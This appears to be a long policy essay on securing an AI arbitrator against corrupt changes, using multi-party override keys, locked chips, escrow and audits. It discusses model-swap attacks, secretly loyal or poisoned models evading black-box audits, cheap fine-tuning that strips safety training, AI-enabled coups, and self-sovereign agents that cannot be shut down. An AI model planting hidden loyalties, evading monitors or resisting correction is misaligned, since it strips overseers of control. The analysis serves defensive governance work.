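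Any such audit also needs test cases that the developer hasn't seen, as the test of a successor does. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) examined nine earlier certification schemes and found that most either didn't say when the developer sees the test data or assumed that the developer's model or training data could be trusted. A developer proposing a new arbitrator should therefore have to submit the digest of the arbitrator's weights before the holders choose the test cases.

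None of this prevents the developer from training another model without keeping any record. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to hold training data, raises the similar problem that a developer could train on private data first and on the trust's data afterwards. A proof of training data is useful when the developer wants the key holders to approve a model, but a developer planning a secret swap won't ask for approval.

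### Chips that hold their owner to a promise

The holders could try to control the chips instead. The sealed AI chips described earlier are known as flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests using them for "binding commitments", in which the owner places its chips under a rule that even the owner can't remove for a fixed period. The chips can prove to outsiders that the rule is in force.

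The developer might, for example, commit its chips for six months to running and fine-tuning only models whose digests three holders have signed. A chip can check a digest but not a rule such as "train no other arbitrator", because the calculation doesn't show what the model is for.

When the six months end, the developer could make the swap the next day. The proposal therefore has the parties promise to renew their commitments some time before those expire. If renewal is due two months before the end and the developer doesn't renew, the shipping firms have two months to move their cases to a human arbitrator. The chips can't easily enforce the promise to renew. Where both sides are making commitments, each could commit a few more chips once the other has done the same. The shipping firms have no chips to commit, so they would have to rely on the warning period.

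A longer term gives the firms more assurance but makes a badly written rule harder to escape. The commitment also depends on how the chips accept new software. Petrie and Aarne point out that an update could change the way a chip approves later updates, and that specific commitments would need a part of the program that nobody can modify. Any mistake in that part would also be permanent.

Other proposals put outsiders in control from the start. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes chips that begin a frontier training run only when every party has approved it with a cryptographic signature. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences that work as temporary passwords. Each one unlocks a set amount of computation, after which the chip stops or slows down until the owner gets a new licence. A licence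 that expires is more reliable than an order to stop, because the owner could block the order from reaching the chip but can't forge a renewal.

None of these chips is on sale. In 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rated the feasibility of chips that run only approved workloads as medium and estimated that they were two to five years away. It also warned that whoever approves the workloads may need substantial access to the developer's algorithms. Al Ramiah and colleagues favour such controls but acknowledge that some of the mechanisms, particularly those that require hardware changes, are not ready for use.

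### Too small to catch

Even finished chips would be a poor defence against a cheap successor. Suppose the developer fine-tunes an open model with 70 billion weights on 400 case files of 25,000 tokens each, or 10 million tokens in all. A common rule of thumb allows six calculations per weight and token, which gives

6 × 70 billion × 10 million = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ calculations

Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ calculations as a possible initial ceiling for training runs. The fine-tuning would need about 2.4 million times fewer, so a rule against large training runs would not cover it.

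The developer could instead account for everything its chips did. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes that chips issue signed receipts for their work. If the receipts add up to the data centre's full capacity, the chips had no time left for a secret job. But the accounts would have to be extremely precise. A data centre with 1,000 chips has 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month, and the fine-tuning above takes about three chip-hours at a realistic speed for a current chip. If receipts were missing for 0.1 per cent of the month's chip-hours, the developer could have used that time to fine-tune more than 200 successors.

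A developer could also use chips that aren't locked. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, say that a chip owner willing to break the rules openly would move its work to unlocked hardware. They expect that governments could exempt gaming chips, which are powerful enough for fine-tuning. Breaking into a few locked chips would also be enough to violate rules on fine-tuning, while violating rules on frontier training would require breaking into many.

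The developer could instead pay another company to do the fine-tuning. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning an OpenAI model on ten examples, through OpenAI's own service, undermined its safety training for less than 20 cents. Teaching a model to decide container disputes is a different task, but the low price shows that changing a model's behaviour can take very little computing power.

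Locked chips would therefore help mainly when the successor has to be a new frontier model. Training one takes thousands of chips for months, and the developer can't easily find that many unlocked chips once most data centres have replaced their old hardware.

### The power to switch off a data centre

A more serious objection is that control over the chips may matter far more than the promise it protects. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* acknowledges that whoever sets the rules can easily exert great power over how people use the chips. If three of the five holders have to sign each licence, any three can refuse and shut down the developer's whole data centre, not only the arbitrator. For example, two shipping firms and a bank could threaten a business worth billions because of a dispute over a few water-damaged containers.

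Requiring more signatures, which is the usual answer, also makes it easier for holders to shut the data centre down. If a licence takes k signatures out of n, n − k + 1 refusals stop the chips, so if all five holders have to sign, a single refusal is enough. A low threshold protects the developer from blackmail, but it also makes it easier for the developer to get a licence it shouldn't have.

Aarne and Petrie address the same problem with governments as the signatories. They suggest that every government should have to approve a new rule, but that a majority could extend the old rules when they expire. No single government could then force concessions from the others by threatening to let the rules lapse. But because new rules would need unanimous approval, the government least worried about a risk would decide whether a rule against it is adopted.

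They also suggest that the chips should always allow some basic level of computation, whatever the signatories do. This is a sensible protection against abuse, but it is a problem for the shipping firms, because a small cluster that can always run anything is also large enough to fine-tune an arbitrator.

A binding commitment avoids much of this danger because the owner writes the rule and the rule ends on a known date. The developer could limit the commitment to the few machines that serve the arbitrator, without affecting the rest of its business. But it could then run a successor on its other machines.

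### Contracts, charters and outside directors

Company rules don't depend on special chips. The promise about the arbitrator's role covers successors of every kind, and it could be part of a contract. The contract should also bind the developer's subsidiaries and anyone who buys the company. Otherwise, the developer could have one of them run the successor.

If the developer breaks the contract, the firms can sue. A court might order the developer to stop if the firms find out in time, but more often they would get money afterwards. The developer could strengthen the threat by depositing a bond with an escrow agent, who would pay it to the firms after a proven breach. In the earlier example, a $60 million bond would raise the penalty *L* from $100 million to $160 million and the successor's expected cost from $40 million to $52 million, just above the $50 million gain. The expected cost would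 still be only $33 million for the kept copy and $16.1 million for the scaffold change, because a bond adds little to the expected cost when the firms are unlikely to discover the breach. Courts in some countries also refuse to enforce a payment that is far out of proportion to the interest it protects.

An escrow agent could be more useful for holding the arbitrator itself. A software company sometimes deposits its source code with an agent, who releases it to customers if the company goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product. The shipping firms could similarly arrange for an agent to give the institute the encrypted weights and the approved scaffold if the developer stops sending cases to the arbitrator. With three signatures, the institute could then run the arbitrator in its own enclave. The developer could still build a successor, but it could no longer take the original away.

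The developer could also write the promise into its charter, the document that sets out how the company is governed. Shareholders can usually amend a charter, though often only with a large majority. A special share that lets the institute veto changes to that clause would make the promise harder to undo. Outside directors could object to a swap, but they generally owe their duties to the company, and shareholders can replace them. An outside auditor could inspect the routing records and interview engineers, which the firms can't do themselves. The auditor would need access at unpredictable times, and it would be safer if somebody other than the developer chose and paid the auditor.

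### A pledge that its author could amend

A company can change its published promises, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sets out which safeguards the company wants in place as its models become more capable. In earlier versions, Anthropic pledged to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

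Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. This argument is reasonable and may be right, but the people who had relied on the pledge had no vote on changing it. A developer that found a better arbitrator could likewise break its promise to the shipping firms and explain its reasons just as sincerely.

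Outside auditors are becoming more common, but not for this purpose. On 29 September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord with President Trump. The Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) and other coverage describe commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Its reported terms don't prevent a company from replacing a model that a customer relies on.

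State laws don't fill this gap either. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to explain how they use outside assessors, but it doesn't oblige them to hire an auditor. It also requires them to publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The shipping firms might learn from the report that a new model exists, but not that it has begun hearing their cases. A small fine-tuned arbitrator would probably fall outside the law, which covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is also about the dangers of frontier models. The shipping firms would have to rely on ordinary contract law.

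### Every lock has a controller

Each of these locks moves the power to break the promise from the developer to somebody else. The escrow agent can release the log, the people who sign chip updates can lift a commitment, and the shareholders can change the charter. The parties can appoint someone to watch the escrow agent, but then they have to trust the watcher, and so on.

The parties can't avoid this regress, but they can choose where to stop. A bank that holds the bond, an institute that lists the approved key and a chip manufacturer on another continent have little reason to conspire over container claims. But more controllers help only if the developer has to corrupt all of them, as with combining several manufacturers' chips. For every lock, the parties therefore have to check whether the developer would need a new controller's signature as well as the others, or could get past the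 lock by bribing the new controller alone.

All of these locks also apply only to people who have agreed to them. A rival developer has its own data, chips and charter, and has made no promises to the shipping firms. Gomes reports that by 2025 the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, and that people could run smaller ones on ordinary consumer hardware. He argues that restrictions in any one country are unlikely to contain them. Locks on the developer's own training wouldn't stop it from downloading such a model or renting a rival's. The honest firm can still refuse that model's rulings if it knows where they came from and its contract allows it.

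## What do the keys still achieve, and when does locking go too far?

Override keys work well against people who don't run the company, such as a bribed engineer or a thief. They deter the developer itself only if somebody also checks the rest of the system and the bribe isn't too large. They also make a faulty agent harder to repair. Locking goes too far when the people who rely on the agent would lose more by waiting for signatures than they are likely to lose from a corrupt change.

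### Who the keys stop

The xAI employee who rewrote Grok's instructions in May 2025 got around the company's review process. A server that rejects instructions without two colleagues' signatures would have been much harder to get around. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, recommend a similar safeguard against "model swap attacks", in which someone trains a corrupted model separately and puts its weights in place of the genuine ones. Several people would have to authorise each deployment, and an independent check would verify that the deployed model is the approved one.

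Suppose a shipping firm offers one of the developer's engineers $2 million to bias the rulings, and getting caught would cost the engineer $5 million in lost earnings and legal trouble. If the engineer can edit the weights alone, with a 20 per cent chance of detection, the expected penalty is $1 million, so the bribe is worth taking. With override keys, the engineer would need three key holders, and one alone costs $60 million in the running example. The engineer couldn't afford a $20 million successor either.

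The engineer could still edit an unlocked scaffold or send a few cases to another model, so the signatures have to cover those changes too. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise recommends that AI companies prevent anyone from swapping a widely deployed model for one with different weights or a different prompt.

A thief who copies the locked file gets only encrypted numbers. Unlike the developer, the thief probably has no case log to train on and no control over where the firms send their documents. The theft would succeed if the developer had left a readable copy somewhere, so even a dishonest developer has a reason to be careful with its copies.

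Foreign intelligence services are harder to stop because they can recruit staff. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that even leading developers admit they can't yet defend against such sophisticated insiders. If the key holders belong to separate organisations, a service has to recruit people in several of them.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, consider senior executives the most serious insider threat. They worry that a small group could use AI to seize control of a country, a much larger concern than container claims. One way to do this is with a secret loyalty, which *A research agenda for secret loyalties* defines as a model's intentionally created and undisclosed orientation towards advancing a particular actor's interests. An arbitrator trained to favour one shipping firm would be a small commercial example.

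Banerjee and Aarne point out that executives can often override security controls and can pass off unusual access as a business need. A rule that three employees must sign is therefore weak against a chief executive who can dismiss all three. The bank and the arbitration institute don't work for the chief executive, which is the main advantage of an override key over an internal approval process.

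| Actor | Measure meant to stop this actor | What the actor can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Lone employee | Several signatures for any change to the weights, scaffold or routing | Talk colleagues into signing |
| Thief | Encrypted weights | Steal a readable copy from before the lock |
| Foreign state with a recruited insider | Key holders in separate organisations, and digests of the weights stored in several places | Recruit more insiders |
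| Senior executive | Key holders outside the company | Order staff to build a successor |
| The developer as a whole | Attested connections, outside audits and a bond | Cheat if the gain is large enough |

### From a quiet edit to a project

A developer that can tilt the rulings by changing one sentence needs only one dishonest person and a few minutes. If the weights and scaffold are locked, it has to prepare another model and divert cases to it, which takes more people and more time. If each person involved has an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting the scheme, the chance that somebody reports it rises from 5 per cent with one person to 46 per cent with twelve.

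Davidson and colleagues argue that even measures a determined leader could remove are worth having, because many people who abuse power are opportunists who might take an easy chance but never plan an elaborate fraud. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* also argues that planting a loyalty should be hard enough, and the punishment severe enough, to deter a rational actor.

This protection may weaken as AI systems take over more of the work. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explains that leaders who want to grab power now depend on many people, some of whom have scruples, and that AI could replace those people. A developer could similarly have AI agents train the arbitrator's successor and reroute cases to it. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* expects attackers to use AI this way, but notes that a human still has to tell the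 AI what to do. It therefore recommends monitoring the messages people send to AIs that do research. An outside auditor would have to hold the logs of those messages, since the developer could delete its own.

Signatures also create evidence. Banerjee and Aarne want a log of who approved each deployment, what testing preceded it and how the model was supposed to behave. If the arbitrator's digest has changed and the log contains no approval, an investigator can show that someone broke the rules and doesn't have to prove that the rulings were biased. If three holders did sign, the investigator knows whom to question.

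These procedures slow down ordinary work, and a company under pressure may drop them. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend making them as convenient as possible in advance, so that a leader has less excuse to remove them. They also admit that their proposals leave a gap, because technical staff fine-tune models all the time, and any fine-tuning could produce a model that ignores its original rules.

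### How large a bribe can the checks deter?

In the running example, a corrupt firm offers the developer $50 million, and the developer loses $100 million if someone catches it. Suppose that attestation, audits and the firms' own checks raise the chance of detection to 60 per cent for a successor, a kept copy or a scaffold change. In millions of dollars:

| Route | Expected cost before | Expected cost with checks | Profit if G = 50 | Profit if G = 70 |
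|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupting three key holders | 110 | 110 | −60 | −40 |
| Successor | 40 | 80 | −30 | −10 |
| Kept copy | 21 | 61 | −11 | 9 |
| Scaffold change | 10.1 | 60.1 | −10.1 | 9.9 |

The cheapest route now costs $60.1 million, so the developer turns down $50 million but accepts $70 million. The promise is therefore good enough for ordinary cases but unsafe for a single enormous one.

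Partial measures do much less. If the parties lock only the scaffold, the developer can still use the copy it kept for $21 million. If they restrict the developer's computing power in addition to the checks, and this triples the cost of training a successor to $60 million, the total cost of that route rises from $80 million to $120 million. But changing the scaffold was already cheaper, at $60.1 million, so the restriction achieves nothing.

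A bond becomes much more useful once detection is likely. If the chance of detection is 60 per cent, deterring a $70 million bribe requires a penalty of about $117 million, and a bond of only $17 million is enough to reach that.

The keys stop the developer from deciding alone which version of the system is approved. The checks compare the running system with that version, so a developer that controlled approval could approve its own altered version and pass every check. The keys are therefore needed even though corrupting their holders is never the easiest way to get around the override.

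### A faulty agent has to be correctable

Keys that keep out a corrupt change can also delay a necessary one. Researchers call an AI agent corrigible if it accepts correction. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains that Soares and colleagues used the term broadly in 2015, to include not deceiving people and repairing broken safety measures. Thornley's narrower version of the shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button and doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing.

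This research is mostly about agents that might resist. A lock can have the same effect as resistance even if the agent would obey, because the program in the enclave rejects any order with too few signatures.

The Off-Switch Game, a model published by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2017, gives a way to estimate what is lost. In the game, according to *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), an agent will accept shutdown if it is trying to do what a human wants but is uncertain what that is. Suppose an agent is considering an action with a 60 per cent chance of doing $10 million of good and a 40 per cent chance of doing $10 million of harm. If nobody can stop it, the action is worth $6 million − $4 million = $2 million on average. If a human knows whether the action will do good or harm, and stops it only when it would do harm, the average rises to $6 million.

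The human also makes mistakes. If the human decides wrongly with probability e, the average value in millions is

6 − 10e

At an error rate of 40 per cent, this falls to 2, and the off-switch no longer has any value. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues more generally that the case for deferring weakens if the human is irrational or the agent is overconfident. It also cites work by Milli and colleagues showing that when people aren't perfectly rational, an agent that acts on their underlying preferences can do better than one that obeys them literally.

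Under the formula, whether a lock helps depends on how well the developer would use the switch. A bribed developer will often use it wrongly, so the shipping firms have good reason to take it away. But if the developer is honest and usually right, a lock that removes the switch costs nearly $4 million per decision in this example. Giving the switch to five key holders makes sense only if they judge better than the developer and can respond in time.

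A planned lock can make it easier to corrupt the model beforehand. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that a planted loyalty usually has to make the model resist correction, or later training may remove it. If an attacker plants one nine months into a year of training, it has to survive the last three months. Planting it at the end would be easier if companies didn't keep updating their models after release. An override key stops those updates for two years, so a loyalty present when the lock begins no longer has to survive any training.

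The firms need the training data to find such a loyalty before they sign. In Lamerton and Roger's *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), auditors who could only question the finished models almost never found the planted loyalty, but an AI monitor that read samples of the training data picked out the poisoned examples.

### Slow, captured and missing key holders

Developers sometimes have to act within minutes. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert about a likely serious security violation is false. It also reports that OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. The company paused again in September and resumed on 1 October, according to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training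 without internet access*.

Outside key holders may not be that fast. If each of the five has a 30 per cent chance of answering within half an hour at night, at least three will answer in time on only 16 per cent of nights, and at least one will on 83 per cent of nights.

The key holders may also be unwilling to sign a repair. Suppose the arbitrator turns out to be accidentally biased towards whoever sent the goods. The firm that usually sends them benefits from the bias, so it has a reason not to sign. If the bank lends to that firm and follows its lead, the repair needs the agreement of all three other holders. Captured holders can therefore do damage by refusing a good change as well as by approving a bad one.

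Some holders will lose their keys. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, which includes many of the world's experts on such schemes, split the key to its online election among three trustees and required all three to decrypt the result. One trustee lost his key, and the association had to annul the election, according to Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. The association then switched to requiring two keys out of three, according to Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025). The election can now survive one lost key, but two trustees acting together can read the votes. The shipping arrangement, which requires three keys out of five, can survive two losses.

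Some agents have no outside key holders. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes "sovereign" agents that run on blockchain-based services and generate their own keys inside an enclave. Nobody, including the person who deployed the agent, can extract those keys or sign in its place. People build such agents to make money, and *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) argues that agents able to pay for and extend their own operation are a near-term possibility. If one of them started causing harm, stopping it might take something as drastic as the split that followed the theft from The DAO. Two shipping firms that want predictable rulings for two years don't need such an agent. They could give theirs a fixed end date and a working off-switch and lose very little predictability.

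How much delay the firms should tolerate depends on what the agent does. Suppose a lock delays each repair by five days, the arbitrator needs six repairs a year, and each day of faulty rulings costs the firms $20,000. The delays then cost $600,000 a year. If the lock also removes a 5 per cent yearly chance of losing $50 million to a corrupt change, it saves an average of $2.5 million a year, far more than the delays cost. If faulty operation cost more than about $83,000 a day, the lock would do more harm than good. A faulty agent controlling the cranes in a busy port could easily cost more than that, especially if the fault could injure someone.

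### One signature to stop, several to alter

Stopping an agent is urgent more often than altering it, so the two don't need the same threshold. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) argues that people must be able to interrupt a running agent and must plan how to recover afterwards, because nobody can rule out failures in advance. The ten principles for managing agents in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) list interruptibility separately from human oversight. For autonomous weapons, Davidson and colleagues suggest requiring several people to approve an order and more people to approve a larger change of strategic objectives.

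For the arbitrator, the rule might be:

- Any one of the five holders can stop it from issuing rulings.
- Any three can restart the same approved version.
- Any four can alter it or appoint a successor.

If a fault appears at night, one holder can stop the arbitrator while the others take a week to agree on a repair. In the meantime the firms can wait or use a human arbitrator, which is probably much less harmful than a week of faulty rulings. The developer can stop the agent in an emergency but can't rewrite it then, when a bad change would be easiest to slip in. The arbitration institute could announce each stop alongside the approved signing key. The firms would then reject any ruling issued during the stop, even if the developer kept the stop order from reaching the enclave.

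This rule makes the power to stop the arbitrator easy to abuse. If each holder has a 5 per cent chance of wanting to stop it for a bad reason during the two years, the chance that at least one does is about 23 per cent. If stopping took three signatures, at least three holders would have to want this, and the chance of that is about 0.1 per cent.

A firm that is about to lose a case has a bad reason to switch off the arbitrator. Suppose it has a 10 per cent chance of winning a $10 million case before the locked arbitrator and a 50 per cent chance before a human. If switching off the arbitrator sends the case to the human, the firm gains $4 million on average. Pending cases should therefore wait for the arbitrator to restart, unless three holders agree to move them. A charge for the delay would also discourage frivolous stops, much as Lohmann's penalty discourages a government from overruling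 its central banker in ordinary years.

The restart rule limits what the developer can achieve by stopping the arbitrator. If the developer stops it before an unwelcome ruling, the honest firm, the bank and the institute can restart it without the other two. The developer could stop it again an hour later, so a second stop by the same holder should need a second signature. The restart works only if the three can be reached and the developer keeps the server running. If the developer shuts the server down, the three would need the encrypted weights from escrow and a machine of their own.

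Separate thresholds can't determine what happens to new cases in the meantime. The developer can stop the arbitrator, announce a safety problem and offer a successor ready to start that afternoon. The problem may be real, perhaps a newly discovered way to hide instructions in a bill of lading, and the successor may be better. But the developer might equally have invented the problem to get its own model into use, and the firms would find it hard to tell which.

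*Corrigibility Transformation* lists a similar requirement for agents, that a corrigible agent must also make any new agents it creates corrigible. The promise about the arbitrator's role places a similar requirement on developers, provided it also covers a replacement brought in for a single day. Until the holders sign, new cases should wait or go to the human arbitrator. The developer can still run the successor agent on another machine and invite the firms to use it, and a firm with a ship waiting in port may well accept.
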